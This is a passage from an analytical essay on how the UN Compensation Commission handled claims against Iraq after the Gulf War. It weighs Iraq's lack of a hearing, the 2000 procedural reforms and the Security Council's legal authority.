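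If Kazazi is right about who owned the claims, the Commission had moved far from the bargains between governments that Crook had in mind. It was closer to deciding a private person's claim for damages, where the defendant normally gets to answer. Calling the Commission "administrative" does not remove this difficulty, because a tax office is also administrative, and it normally shows taxpayers its figures and lets them object.

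### The tribunal in The Hague

The designers saw a warning in the tribunal that the United States and Iran set up in 1981 under the Algiers Accords, which resolved the hostage crisis at the American embassy in Tehran. When McGovern wrote in 2009, the tribunal had been working for more than 26 years with no end in sight. *International claims commissions balancing state responsibility and individual rights*, a comparison from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, counts about 4,000 claims and over $2.5 billion in awards. Crook later wrote that the tribunal's neglect of some 2,800 small claims "taught harsh lessons in fairness". Critics also accused the Iranian judges and lawyers of stalling, though de Silva allows that the Iranians may have thought their conduct justified. Kazazi and Michael Raboin, the Commission's deputy executive secretary, had both come from the tribunal,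 where Raboin had been deputy agent for the United States. According to de Silva, both disliked any procedure that Iraq could use to cause delay.

The tribunal's record is a good reason to decide small claims in bulk but a weaker reason to keep files from Iraq. McGovern lists what the designers disliked about the tribunal, including its expense, slow pace, preference for businesses and governments, and judges appointed by the two hostile states. The Commission could have avoided all of these and still sent Iraq the documents on a large claim with a fixed deadline for its response, as the Secretariat's draft of March 1992 had proposed. Iraq might have given the panels a great many objections to read, but a panel could have gone ahead once the deadline passed, whether or not Iraq had finished.

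### Refugees before companies

Wooldridge and Elias, two members of the Commission's staff writing in a personal capacity, make the humanitarian argument for speed in *Humanitarian considerations in the work of the United Nations Compensation Commission* (2003). They describe how the Governing Council classed the small individual claims as urgent in its first decision. Panels had only four months to review each instalment of these claims. No company or government could collect anything until every successful individual claimant had received a first payment of up to $2,500. Alzamora, the Executive Secretary, pointed out that such a sum might look tiny to Westerners but could make all the difference to someone starting again from nothing in a small town in Bangladesh.

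The Commission took this priority seriously. In 1996, before any money had arrived from new Iraqi oil sales, the Governing Council let the Secretariat use a large part of the Commission's own budget to pay people who had been seriously injured or had lost a family member. The Secretariat nearly ran out of operating funds later that year. By the end of the first round of payments in 1999, the Commission had made about $3.25 billion available for nearly 1.5 million people.

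Quick decisions did not always lead to quick payment, however. Owen reported in the *Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law* in 1998 that the Commission had processed 2.4 million claims and awarded $6 billion in its first seven years but had paid victims only a little over $730 million, mainly because Iraq refused to sell oil on the UN's terms. In hindsight, the Commission could have given Iraq a few more months to comment on many of the small claims without making refugees wait any longer for their money. Its designers could not be sure of that, since the Secretary-General had expected in 1991 that Iraqi oil exports would reach $21 billion by 1993.

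The priority for individuals also does little to justify excluding Iraq from the large claims. Companies and governments had to wait for their money until the first round ended in 1999, even if a panel decided their claims earlier. Giving Iraq six months to answer a company's claim in 1996 would have taken some of a panel's time, but it need not have delayed anyone's payment. Wooldridge and Elias make a strong case for the treatment of the refugees, but it does not extend to large claims such as an oil company's.

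### Rough justice and practical justice

McGovern describes the Commission as partly political and partly judicial. He calls the result "rough justice", meaning that it gives up some accuracy in individual cases so that many people can get some compensation before time and money run out.

For claims up to $100,000, the Governing Council required only the "reasonable minimum" of evidence that the circumstances allowed, and ordinarily less for claims under $20,000. It also limited compensation for the mental pain of a husband's, child's or parent's death to $15,000 per claimant. The limit was harsh on widows, but it also protected Iraq from owing one family far more because that family had a better lawyer.

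In 1995, a panel dealing with departure claims also defended this approach on the grounds that judging mass claims one at a time would cause unacceptable delays and add greatly to claimants' costs, and even more to respondents'. Iraq was paying for the Commission, so this argument addresses part of the critics' complaint about costs. Separate hearings on departure claims worth a few thousand dollars each could have cost Iraq more than they saved.

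McGovern thinks the closest models for the small claims were American facilities that compensate large groups of injured people. His appendix lists asbestos bankruptcies, with more than a million claims, and the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that led to 300,000. In both, the parties themselves decided how to value the injuries. Congress set up the fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, and the US government paid about $7 billion from it. In these schemes the payer or its own legislature helped settle the rough rules, whereas Iraq had no part in writing the rules that the Commission applied to it.

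McGovern concedes that Iraq's absence probably affected the result in individual cases and so weakened the Commission's legitimacy "at the detail level", although he doubts that it changed the total. This may be tolerable for small claims, because if a panel pays some people a bit too much and others a bit too little, the mistakes partly cancel out across several hundred thousand claims, as long as they aren't all in the same direction. A mistake in a single $500 million claim isn't offset this way, so rough justice is a much better defence of the small claims than of the large ones.

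*The UN Compensation Commission* (2004), an article on the Commission's legitimacy, describes it as a "curious creation", part administrative claims procedure and part international tribunal, and treats that mixture as a source of difficulty. Because of the mixture, defenders could change standards, calling the Commission political when someone asked for Iraq to have the rights it would have in court, and stressing its judicial side when someone doubted its findings.

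Caron and Brian Morris preferred the kinder term "practical justice". Their 2002 article, *Practical Justice, Not Retribution*, discussed the Commission's achievements, legitimacy and fairness. Caron still thought highly of the Commission in *The United Nations Compensation Commission* (2015), where he ranked it "by almost any standard" among the most significant international institutions to have dealt with a disaster of that size.

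The phrase "not retribution" is a reply to critics who compared the scheme to Versailles, and some evidence supports that description. Iraq had to compensate people for direct losses, and the panels did not add a fine. When the Security Council asked the Secretary-General how much Iraq should pay each year, it told him to consider the needs of the Iraqi people, the country's capacity to pay and the state of its economy. He recommended a limit of 30 per cent of oil revenue. The Council cut the rate to 5 per cent in 2003, and payments stopped from 2014 to 2017.

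That limit applied to each year's payments and not to the total, so Iraq went on paying for about a quarter of a century. De Silva also believes that in the early 1990s the United States, Britain and France wanted to punish Iraq as well as compensate their allies. Even if he is right, the awards could still match the damage, because the evidence about oil revenue bears only on whether the scheme was meant as a punishment, not on whether it was accurate. "Practical justice" is therefore a fair description of what the Commission did for many refugees, but Iraq could accept all of this and still complain that nobody had let it check the amounts it was charged.

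### Checking claims without an opponent

Critics object that Iraq could not see the claims, and defenders reply that somebody else was examining them. Wooldridge and Elias add that the inquisitorial procedure limited claimants as well as Iraq. In many cases a claimant could make only one submission to prove a loss, though Iraq usually could make none.

The checks on large claims were strict. In 1999 a panel reviewing claims by foreign construction and engineering companies wrote that it expected a "coherent, logical and sufficiently evidenced file". It made allowances for people who had fled for their lives and for looted offices in Kuwait. But looting did not explain why a company could not produce records from its head office abroad. If a company had no documents, no good explanation and no other evidence, the panel had no basis for recommending an award.

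The panels also checked the smaller claims. They compared them with the reports of UN missions that had visited Kuwait soon after the war, and experts in fields such as disaster medicine and psychiatry advised on the injury claims. The category B claims, for serious injury or death, were few enough for the panel to review most of them individually. The Governing Council also rejected several thousand requests to file late, which it would probably not have done if its only aim had been to maximize Iraq's liability.

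Consistency was another safeguard. The Commission kept an electronic index of its earlier decisions and legal memoranda, and the staff and panels treated these much as judges in Britain or America treat precedents, so two companies with the same problem should have received the same answer. But a panel might have settled a point in an early case without hearing Iraq's arguments, and later panels could then have repeated any mistake it made.

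Good accountants can find a missing receipt, a double claim or an inflated repair bill without help from the other side, but it is harder for them to spot a genuine document that leaves out important facts. Suppose a contractor had worked for an Iraqi ministry before the war. The ministry might have known that it had already paid one of the invoices, or that the contractor's own mistakes had stopped work on the site months before the invasion. The accountants in Geneva could ask only the contractor about these things.

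De Silva saw a similar problem while working on the environmental claims. The panel relied on outside consultants for its findings of fact, chiefly Industrial Economics, a commercial firm in Boston. Their advice was confidential and nobody independently tested it, so in his view the panel and its legal staff had little choice but to defer to them. He also says that one of the three commissioners, José Allen, often raised questions that sent the consultants back to investigate. Allen, an American lawyer who had defended large companies against pollution claims, was as neutral as his colleagues, but he was used to looking for holes in the other side's case. In most claims, Iraq's lawyers never got the chance to challenge the evidence in this way.

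The award on Egypt's claim for its workers' missing transfers is a poor test of neutral checking, although it appears to be a great success for it. The claim covered some 1.2 million individual claims, and the panel awarded about $84.4 million for 223,000 workers. But this was one of the panels that had asked Iraq for a reply, so the result doesn't show what it would have found alone.

McGovern thinks transparency did more than anything else to make the procedure legitimate. De Silva, who cites McGovern's article approvingly on other points, does not think the Commission was transparent. They are probably thinking of different things. De Silva counted 182 panel reports on the Commission's website, which outsiders could check for weak reasoning or inconsistent rules. Outsiders were much less able to check the panels' facts, because they would have needed the secret claim files to find a false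 invoice.

### How independent the decision-makers were

Defenders also answered the charge that Iraq's enemies were judging it. The three members of each panel had to come from different countries, and the Commission modelled its rules for appointing them and handling conflicts of interest on the UN's arbitration rules. The Governing Council had final authority, but McGovern says that in practice it left most decisions to the commissioners. Kazazi also cites the absence of a veto on the Council and its practice of deciding by consensus.

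Consensus gave Iraq some protection when it had friends on the Governing Council. In 2000, according to press reports that de Silva cites, France and Russia held up the $15.9 billion award to Kuwait's state oil company. Both countries wanted to trade with Iraq again. But this was hardly a substitute for a hearing, since it depended on which members wanted to trade with Iraq and had little to do with whether Kuwait had proved its loss.

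The environmental panel was not hostile to Iraq. De Silva describes all three of its commissioners, and at first all of its legal staff, as strong supporters of due process for Iraq. He also reports that managers reprimanded some staff who argued for due process or more openness. Many staff hoped for another UN job once the Commission closed, so they had good reason not to annoy their superiors. Raboin, one of those managers, became a consultant to Kuwait in 2007 and advised it on spending its environmental awards. De Silva is careful not to suggest anything improper, and none of this shows that a panel favoured a claimant. But this defence of the procedure depends on neutral staff protecting an absent respondent's interests, and by De Silva's account, that could be awkward for them.

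### Protecting claimants from Iraq

Giving Iraq the files could have put some people in danger. The individual claims covered torture, sexual assault, hostage-taking and weeks spent hiding from Iraqi soldiers. Saddam Hussein's government, whose agents were responsible for many of these harms, stayed in power until 2003 and would have received the victims' names and statements. Some victims were still within its reach; the Governing Council extended the filing deadline for people Iraq was still detaining when the normal deadline passed.

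De Silva's account of the drafting does not include the risk of retaliation among the members' reasons. They worried about delay, and some thought Iraq could not say anything useful about injuries and departures because every person's circumstances were different. People may therefore have thought of the retaliation justification later, but it is still a good one for the claimants who were in real danger.

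The case for hiding claimants' identities from Iraq is stronger for some claims than for others. A worker who had returned to Dhaka probably had little to fear from Iraq, while a Kuwaiti whose brother was still missing there had a great deal. The Commission could have replaced names with numbers and shown Iraq the rest of the file. That would have left Iraq almost nothing to check in a departure claim. But Iraq could still have questioned the stock in a claim for a looted shop, or the salary or employer in a claim for unpaid wages, without learning who the claimant was.

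Companies and governments did not face this kind of danger, although they might have feared for their business. In 2000 Iraq reportedly threatened to cancel contracts if the Governing Council approved Kuwait's oil award, but that threat was aimed at the states making the decision, and hiding the claimants' names would not have prevented it. A construction firm looking for new work in Baghdad might well have preferred, understandably, to keep its claim quiet. But that is a poor reason for hiding a claim worth tens of millions of dollars from the country that would have to pay it.

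## The case for giving Iraq more say in larger claims

Some people who knew the Commission well thought it was right to process refugees' claims in bulk, but wrong to give Iraq as little say when a government or an oil company claimed billions. De Silva (2016), who argues this in the most detail, accepts in *Reflections on the United Nations Compensation Commission Experience* that mass methods may have been justified for individuals, who were numerous, needed the money urgently and might have faced retaliation from Iraq. In his thesis he argues that these reasons did not apply to the company and government claims that panels were considering by 1996. Some of those claimants were rich states and corporations, and the awards could keep Iraq in debt for years.

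*The United Nations Compensation Commission and the Balancing of Rights* (Chung 2005), a law review article about the individual claims, starts from the problem that neither side could prove much. Refugees had often left their papers behind, and Iraq rarely knew what they had owned. Chung concludes that the procedure protected both sides because the panels investigated for themselves and took many of their facts from reports by disinterested outsiders. He thinks any future commission for individual victims of war will need to do the same.

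Outside reports can establish that soldiers looted a district, but not that a particular family there owned a piano. Iraq could not have said much about what the family owned either, so sending it the claim file would have added little.

Chung's article is about individuals, so it supports only the first half of de Silva's position. But his reasoning depends on both sides lacking evidence, and that was much less true of foreign contractors and the Iraqi ministries that had hired them.

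### Weighing the cost of a hearing

American courts use a three-part test to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. It comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case in which George Eldridge argued that the government should have given him a hearing before it stopped his disability benefits. The Supreme Court considered how much he stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake that a hearing would prevent, and how much money and effort extra hearings would require from the government.

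Eldridge lost because the Court thought officials could judge most disability cases from medical reports, and because he could still have a full hearing afterwards. But the rules already let people in his position see the evidence and reply in writing before their benefits stopped, which is more than Iraq could do for most large claims.

The test never bound the Commission, but it helps show why the size of a claim matters. The Commission paid about 852,500 category A claims a total of $3.15 billion, or some $3,700 each. If each hearing had cost $2,000 for a room, an interpreter, someone to preside and someone to speak for Iraq, hearings on the successful claims alone would have cost $1.7 billion, more than half of what the claimants received. (The $2,000 is assumed, not taken from the Commission's accounts.) Iraq would have had to defeat 54 per cent of those claims for the hearings to save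 as much money as they cost.

Where the amounts were fixed, Iraq would have had little to contest beyond dates and identities. Hearing every claim would also have taken too long. If each panel heard six cases a day on 250 days a year, nineteen panels would have needed about 32 years to hear the 923,158 claims filed.

By contrast, a $2,000 hearing on a $2 billion claim would cost one millionth of the amount in dispute. A proper hearing would cost far more, and the environmental claims give a real example. Payne (2016), in *Legal Liability for Environmental Damage*, reports that Iraq eventually got $14 million from the Compensation Fund for lawyers and experts. The environmental awards came to $5.26 billion, so this spending would have paid for itself if Iraq's arguments had reduced them by about 0.3 per cent. The $14 million excludes the panel's own time, but even if the cost had been five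 times as high, a reduction of under 1.5 per cent would have covered it.

The case is less clear for ordinary company claims. By Payne's figures, 4,048 successful company claims brought in $26.3 billion. The average falls to about $2.9 million without the award for Kuwait's lost oil production and sales, which UNCC (2023) puts at $14.7 billion (the $15.9 billion mentioned earlier comes from press reports). Again assuming that it would have cost $100,000 to send Iraq a typical file and consider its reply, the reply would have had to reduce the average award by 3.5 per cent to cover the expense. A competent accountant with access to Iraqi records might often have achieved that. The case for showing Iraq the file therefore begins with claims of a few million dollars, well below the multibillion-dollar claims people usually have in mind.

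The test also weakens part of the defence of the small-claims procedure. The test rules out 900,000 separate hearings, but it does not rule out a single hearing on the computer matching and sampling used to decide all of those claims. Even at a cost of $1 million, that hearing would have paid for itself if it had exposed errors in one of every 3,000 payments.

In this kind of balancing test, a hearing is valuable mainly because it helps avoid mistakes. The calculation will seem irrelevant to anyone who thinks a state has a right to respond before others spend its money, whether or not the response changes anything.

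### Four years of requests

On 26 July 1996, three days before the oil-well hearing opened in Geneva, Iraq asked the Governing Council to recognise its right to defend itself with lawyers and experts of its own choice. It wanted to pay them with Iraqi money that the Commission administered, and it wanted new rules that would let it take part at every level. The Council replied that it welcomed Iraq's participation within the existing rules, and referred the rest to the Security Council.

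The question stayed with the Security Council until 2000, when the Security Council sent it back. According to the UNCC press release *Governing Council of United Nations Compensation Commission Approves Awards* (2000), the Security Council agreed in September that the Commission should review its procedures before the end of the year. De Silva sees this as the same tactic the Security Council had used in 1991, when it left the rules on Iraq's role to the Governing Council. Sending the question to New York also gave the United States and its allies more time to consult their governments.

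In the sessions before the review, Iraq's sympathisers on the Governing Council wanted to give the country legal assistance and to check whether panels were meeting minimum standards in the large cases. Their opponents answered that it was too late to change the procedure, that Iraq already had qualified lawyers and the money to pay them, and that the Commission could not spend its funds on helping Iraq.

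The point about timing was partly valid, since the panels had finished most of the small claims, but the environmental panel was just starting on claims worth about $85 billion. The point about money left out the limits sanctions put on Iraq's spending.

De Silva found no record of which states made which arguments, so he infers their positions from events outside the Commission. France had broken with the United States and Britain over their bombing of Iraq in December 1998, and Owen had noted that year that international business was pressing UN members to bring Iraq back into the world economy. In the summer of 2000, France and Russia were holding up the Kuwaiti oil award. During the delay, according to press reports that de Silva cites, Russia's UN ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, asked the Security Council to investigate the Commission and cut its share of Iraq's oil revenue from 30 to 20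 per cent. The United States threatened to force a vote in the Governing Council, which had always decided by consensus.

By the end of the year both sides had gained something, and Kuwait had its award. On 5 December the Security Council adopted Resolution 1330. The United Nations reported that the Compensation Fund received 25 per cent of Iraq's oil proceeds under the resolution. Two days after its adoption, the Governing Council changed the procedure in Iraq's favour.

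De Silva thinks it more than likely that the United States and Britain accepted a larger role for Iraq in exchange for keeping most of the sanctions, though he concedes that he has no evidence of a deal. The dates fit his theory, but they would also fit if governments with several disputes over Iraq had simply settled them before the same deadline. If he is right, Iraq got a better hearing partly because it had oil and contracts to offer, and a respondent with nothing similar to offer might have made the same complaint for years without success.

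The environmental panel pressed for change from inside the Commission. In January 2000 it asked the Secretariat to find a quick way to send claim files to Iraq. In October it ordered oral proceedings on its first claims, two months before the Governing Council changed the procedure. De Silva believes the Commission's managers then persuaded the Governing Council to approve what the panel was already doing. He joined the panel's legal staff only in September 2002, and he has a reason to think well of his colleagues. He admits that the managers, or the Governing Council itself, may deserve more of the credit.

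### What the Governing Council changed in December 2000

In Decision 114, the Governing Council adopted the conclusions of a working group that had reviewed the procedure. By de Silva's account, these set out four situations in which a panel was to send Iraq the claim file:

- the claimant wanted more than $100 million
- Iraq was a party to a contract behind the claim
- the loss had happened in Iraq
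- the panel thought Iraq's reply would help it check or value the claim

Iraq was to receive the claim file before proceedings began, and to have an additional six months to reply if the claim exceeded $1 billion.

These criteria come close to the balancing test. The $100 million threshold covers claims where Iraq had the most to lose. The rules about contracts and losses in Iraq cover claims where it probably had evidence that nobody else could supply.

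The threshold was high, however, compared with the average company claim of about $12 million. If a company had lost property in Kuwait and had no contract with Iraq, a panel could still decide its claim after showing Iraq only an Article 16 report. Panels also kept their discretion, and the Governing Council only encouraged them to apply the criteria consistently.

According to De Silva's thesis, the decision said that panels should hold oral hearings on claims of $1 billion or more. The Governing Council only encouraged hearings for other substantial environmental claims and for claims that raised significant technical, legal or factual issues. De Silva's 2016 chapter calls hearings in environmental cases "mandatory", and Payne also writes of a decision requiring them, but the thesis, which covers the terms in more detail, is probably the better guide. The difference had little effect on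 the environmental claims because their panel held oral proceedings on every group of them.

The panel for Kuwait's other government claims sent Iraq the files but refused requests for oral hearings in three of its five instalments. Four of the five were decided between 2001 and 2003, according to the UN Compensation Commission's list of decisions, so at least one refusal, and probably more, came after the reform.

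### Money for lawyers and experts

In December 2000, the working group could not agree on paying for Iraq's defence and instead recommended that the environmental panel use its own experts to bring out the full range of views, including Iraq's. This would have left Iraq depending on the panel's consultants to make its case.

The members moved closer over the following months. According to a press release of 2 April (UNCC 2001), they had discussed money for Iraq's responses to "claims in general" but agreed in principle to fund experts only for the environmental claims. The agreement was "without prejudice" to the members' positions, so opponents could accept the payment without conceding that Iraq was entitled to it.

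The UNCC's Governing Council approved the arrangement on 19 June 2001 in Decision 124, *Decision concerning the arrangement to provide technical assistance to Iraq* (2001). De Silva puts the limit on funding at $5 million. Two days after the decision, the Council approved the first environmental awards, so the money came too late for those claims. Because of administrative delays, Iraq's lawyers and experts were not in place until the summer of 2002.

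Iraq later asked for another $4 million for the last two instalments, and the Governing Council took up the request in UNCC's *Decision concerning the continuation of technical assistance to Iraq* (2004). The total eventually reached $14 million, nearly three times the original limit. The money came out of the Compensation Fund, so it was Iraq's own oil money.

The official reason for helping Iraq only with environmental claims was that they were complex and had few precedents in international practice. De Silva doubts this, since the oil-well claims and Kuwait's other government claims were at least as complicated, yet Iraq got no help with them. He suspects that lobbying by the environmental panel and its staff is the better explanation.

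Payne, who had also been a lawyer in the environmental programme, gives Iraq more of the credit. Iraq had used some of the earlier hearings for political speeches. In 2000 the panel for oil claims noted "with some disappointment" that Iraq had ignored its questions. The panel ended the proceedings as soon as the Iraqi delegation had spoken. For the environmental claims, Schneider and Iraq's other lawyers advised Iraq that confrontation would not work, and it chose to cooperate.

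Critics of Iraq could say that it had wasted its earlier chances and would have wasted more. De Silva replies that a procedure that shuts a state out encourages it to boycott the parts still open to it, but he grants that a still-hostile Iraq might have ignored the new rules. Iraq's attitude and the Commission's treatment of it improved at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused the other.

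### Opening the environmental files

In a table in his 2016 chapter, De Silva rates Iraq's participation in each of the five environmental instalments. The version below merges a few of its rows and columns. "Significant" is short for his "sometimes significant participation", and the years are when the Governing Council approved the awards.

| Iraq's part in the claims | First (2001) | Second (2002) | Third (2003) | Fourth and fifth (2004–2005) |
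|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 16 reports and basic claim documents | Significant | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| Written responses to claims | Limited | Limited | Significant | Significant |
| Oral proceedings | Limited | Limited | Significant | Significant |
| Legal and technical aid from the Fund | Little or none | Limited | Significant | Significant |
| Requests for documents | Little or none | Little or none | Significant | Significant |
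| Claimants' monitoring studies | Not applicable | Not applicable | Significant | Significant |
| Claimants' answers to the panel's questions | Little or none | Little or none | Significant | Significant |
| Meetings with the panel's consultants | Little or none | Little or none | Limited | Significant |

Iraq's role grew greatly with the third instalment, which began the last 31 of the 168 claims. The earlier claims were mostly for studies of the damage and the cost of emergency work, while the later ones included Saudi Arabia's demand for nearly $20 billion to treat illnesses it blamed on the war. De Silva says Iraq's written and oral arguments improved markedly at this stage and affected some of the results.

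The claimants' answers to the panel's questions were the hardest documents for Iraq to get. Article 34 of the rules allowed the panel to question claimants, and the Commission treated both the questions and the answers as confidential. During the first two instalments, some of the panel's legal officers sent Iraq such material anyway, and the managers severely reprimanded them.

By January 2003 the answers contained much of the evidence for the third instalment, including documents that Iraq's lawyers had requested. The panel agreed to release the material, but not in question-and-answer form, so a legal officer had to remove or rephrase the questions and type up the answers as a new document. The panel also let Iraq have fifty research studies that Kuwait had submitted in reply to its questions.

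Later that year the panel dropped this awkward compromise. Until then the staff had notified claimants before each release so that they could black out sensitive passages. Because thousands of pages were arriving from six countries, the panel replaced these notices with a single warning that anything a claimant submitted, including its answers, might go to Iraq. Claimants now had to remove sensitive passages before submitting their papers. The change gave Iraq more to read and saved the Commission time.

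In November 2003 the panel issued guidelines that allowed Iraq's experts to question the panel's consultants. Claimants' experts had been able to talk to the consultants since the first instalment. De Silva's table lists a limited role for Iraq in such meetings for the third instalment, but he writes in his thesis that Iraq had none until the fourth.

He connects these later steps with the American-led invasion of March 2003, which turned the United States and Britain from Iraq's adversaries into its protectors. The hearing on the third instalment took place during the invasion, and Schneider told the panel that Iraq was under attack as he spoke on its behalf. The invasion probably explains why the managers stopped objecting. But it cannot explain the release of the answers in January or the earlier funding and hearings, which all came before it. For three years the panel had wanted Iraq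 to have the evidence, and Iraq met less resistance once the United States and Britain became its protectors.

### What stayed closed

Iraq never had the right to inspect the damaged sites. The commissioners, their consultants and the Secretariat's staff could visit them, while Iraq's experts had to work from other people's samples and photographs. This was a serious handicap for example on the Saudi coast, where the parties disagreed about how to clean more than 600 kilometres of shoreline. De Silva finds the restriction unfair but understandable, since the sites were in neighbouring countries. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia would not have welcomed Iraqi officials, particularly before 2003. They might have accepted independent scientists hired by Iraq, perhaps accompanied by the panel's own consultants.

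Iraq also could not see the consultants' advice to the panel, or all of the exchanges between the panel and the claimants. The Governing Council's sessions were closed to the public, according to the *Governing Council* page on the UNCC's website.

No one gained a right of appeal either. Payne reports that some claimants tried to use the procedure for correcting clerical errors to have unfavourable awards reconsidered, and that the Commission made corrections only on the narrow grounds in the rules. The lack of an appeal mattered less for the last environmental claims, where Iraq had seen most of the claimants' evidence. But when the Governing Council adopted Decision 114, the Commission had already awarded more than $32 billion of the eventual $52.4 billion. Those awards stayed final, including the many that panels had recommended without showing Iraq the file.

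## Did the Security Council owe Iraq a hearing?

In 2001, the Governing Council agreed to pay for Iraq's environmental experts but avoided deciding whether Iraq was entitled to the help. Iraq had claimed for ten years that it was entitled to much more. Whether Iraq was legally right depends on what powers the UN Charter gives the Security Council and on what Iraq agreed to after the war. There is also a moral question about what a hearing is for and whether a state can deserve one as a person does.

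### Police powers and private claims

The Security Council created the Commission under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to the peace and acts of aggression. Under Article 39, the Council decides whether such a threat or act exists and which measures to take to maintain or restore peace. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as trade embargoes and cutting diplomatic relations, and Article 42 covers military action. Member states must carry out these decisions. But Article 24(2) requires the Council to act consistently with the purposes and principles of the United Nations, so its powers have some legal limit.

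Graefrath reads Chapter VII as a grant of police powers, which allow the Council to stop a war and act against the state that started it, but not to decide how much compensation that state owes. He would leave the amount to the states concerned, or to a court if they cannot agree. By the time the Council set up the Commission, the fighting had ended and Iraq had accepted liability in principle, so he could not see how valuing a contractor's lost machinery would restore peace.

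His best evidence is how the Council had handled earlier cases. In 1970 it demanded that Portugal compensate Guinea for an armed attack, and asked the Secretary-General to help Guinea's government assess the damage. It made similar demands of South Africa after attacks on Angola and Lesotho. In 1981 it found that Iraq was entitled to redress from Israel, which had bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The Council did not fix an amount or create a body to examine claims in any of these cases. In 1976 the British representative objected to even mentioning compensation for Angola, because "the Security Council is not a court of law", and his French colleague agreed, though both countries sponsored Resolution 687 fifteen years later.

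Some members raised the same objection in 1991. Yemen's representative accepted that Iraq was responsible but wanted "a neutral party" to decide the claims, and Cuba's representative thought the International Court of Justice should decide them. According to Graefrath, the British representative replied only that the Council should neither forget compensation nor cripple Iraq with it. Cuba voted against the resolution and Yemen abstained.

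The Commission was a new use of the Council's powers, but that alone didn't make it illegal. The Council had rarely used Chapter VII during the Cold War, when either side could veto most proposals, so there were many things it had never tried. Graefrath concedes that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples. The American international lawyer Oscar Schachter thought the Council could take "almost any action" reasonably related to restoring peace in the Gulf.

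Graefrath answers that this view would let the Council do whatever it liked by calling it a peace measure, and would make it a world government restrained only by the veto. He is right to worry about that. But he also claims that disputes over compensation are unlikely to endanger peace, and one of his own examples suggests otherwise. In 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr after the Reparation Commission found that Germany had failed to pay. Graefrath uses the occupation to warn against collecting debts by force, but it also gives the Council a reason to want a say in how states settle such debts.

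### A staff tribunal and a war crimes tribunal

Article 29 of the Charter allows the Council to create subsidiary organs, but Graefrath insists that they cannot have powers the Council itself lacks.

The International Court of Justice had rejected a similar argument in 1954. During the anti-communist investigations in the United States, the Secretary-General dismissed some American staff, and the UN's Administrative Tribunal awarded compensation to eleven of them. The United States did not want the UN to pay, and the General Assembly asked the Court whether it could refuse. In its advisory opinion, *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal*, the Court held by nine votes to three that the Assembly could not. The Court reasoned that although the Assembly had no judicial functions itself, its power to regulate staff relations allowed it to create a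 genuine court.

On 2 October 1995, some months after Graefrath's article, the Appeals Chamber of the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled on whether the Council had the power to create the tribunal. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial there, accused of atrocities in prison camps, argued that it did not. Graefrath had listed the tribunal's founding resolution among recent examples of the overreach he saw in the Iraqi case. The Appeals Chamber agreed with Graefrath that the Council was not above the law, but it ruled against Tadić. It held that the Council had wide discretion in choosing its means and that Article 41 was broad enough to cover a court. It relied on the 1954 opinion to explain how a political body without judicial powers could create a court.

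These two decisions badly weaken Graefrath's argument. If the Council can respond to a war by creating a court with the power to imprison someone for life, it is hard to see why it cannot create a body that orders a state to pay. But the judges in Tadić's case were ruling on the legality of their own tribunal, and no international court has ruled on the legality of the Commission.

But the same decisions strengthen Hazel Fox's argument that a minimum of natural justice applied whatever the legal basis of the procedure. The Court's answer in 1954 depended on the Administrative Tribunal being an independent and truly judicial body. The Assembly could not revise the Tribunal's judgments, and the Secretary-General appeared before it as a party. In Tadić, the judges said that an international criminal court had to offer guarantees of fairness and even-handedness, and found that the tribunal's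 statute provided them. Iraq, by contrast, was not a party before the Commission, and the Governing Council could change the amount a panel recommended.

A defender could reply that the Commission was never meant to be a court, as the Secretary-General said in 1991. Because the two decisions were about courts, they would then be weaker evidence of how the Commission should have treated Iraq, but also weaker support for its existence. Graefrath also points out that checking claims, weighing evidence and valuing losses are the work of courts, whatever the UN calls the people doing it.

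The Charter offers some support for a hearing. Article 24(2) obliges the Council to respect the UN's purposes, which are listed in Article 1. That article puts no condition on collective measures against aggression, but it requires the settlement of disputes to conform to "the principles of justice and international law". Driving Iraq out of Kuwait was plainly a collective measure. Deciding whether Iraq owed a particular company $3 million or $5 million looks much more like settling a dispute, as Graefrath always said it was. He may have been wrong that the Council couldn't decide such claims but right that doing so was dispute settlement, in which case the Council had a duty to do it justly. The Charter's wording is too general to establish whether justice required sending Iraq every file, but deciding large claims without showing Iraq any details is hard to reconcile with that wording.

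### What Iraq accepted on 6 April

If Iraq agreed to the procedure, it can hardly complain that the procedure was unfair. The UN Secretary-General's *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Paragraph 19 of Security Council Resolution* (1991) gives paragraph 19 of Resolution 687 as the legal basis for Iraq's payments and notes that Iraq had officially accepted the resolution. Graefrath takes this as an appeal to Iraq's consent.

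Iraq accepted the resolution under heavy pressure. The formal ceasefire depended on its acceptance, the Council had not withdrawn its authorisation to use force, and foreign troops still held part of Iraqi territory. The Government of Iraq's *Cartas idénticas de fecha 6 de abril de 1991* (1991), a letter from the foreign minister that the UN published in Spanish, attacks the resolution as unjust for several pages before stating that Iraq had no alternative but to accept it. The Institute for Palestine Studies' chronology entry *Saturday, April 6, 1991* quotes the speaker of Iraq's National Assembly as saying there was "no other choice than to accept it".

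Pressure alone does not invalidate Iraq's acceptance. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by using or threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. Even if that rule applied to a Council resolution, it would not void Iraq's acceptance, because the Council had authorised the force used against Iraq. Losers usually accept peace terms because the alternative is more war, and few wars could end by agreement if that made the terms invalid. The pressure is still a good reason to read Iraq's acceptance narrowly, without inferring promises that Iraq never made.

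Iraq accepted more than a duty to pay. In Resolution 687, the Security Council announced a fund and a commission, and in paragraph 19 it told the Secretary-General to recommend "appropriate procedures" for evaluating losses, verifying claims and resolving disputed ones. Graefrath objects that this paragraph was an instruction to the Secretary-General and could not bind Iraq. Strictly speaking he is right, but a government that had read the resolution could not have expected to settle everything in private talks with Kuwait.

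The same paragraph is evidence that Iraq had not agreed to stay silent. A dispute can be resolved only if someone disputes the claim, and Iraq, as the country paying, was the obvious party to do so. In its letter, Iraq also complained that the resolution was unclear about Iraq's part in the consultations on carrying it out, and called its effective participation in all of them indispensable. The complaint covered the whole resolution, including the border with Kuwait and the destruction of Iraqi weapons, so it was not a specific demand to see claim files. Even so, Iraq asked for a role on the day it accepted the resolution, and it protested again on 27 May.

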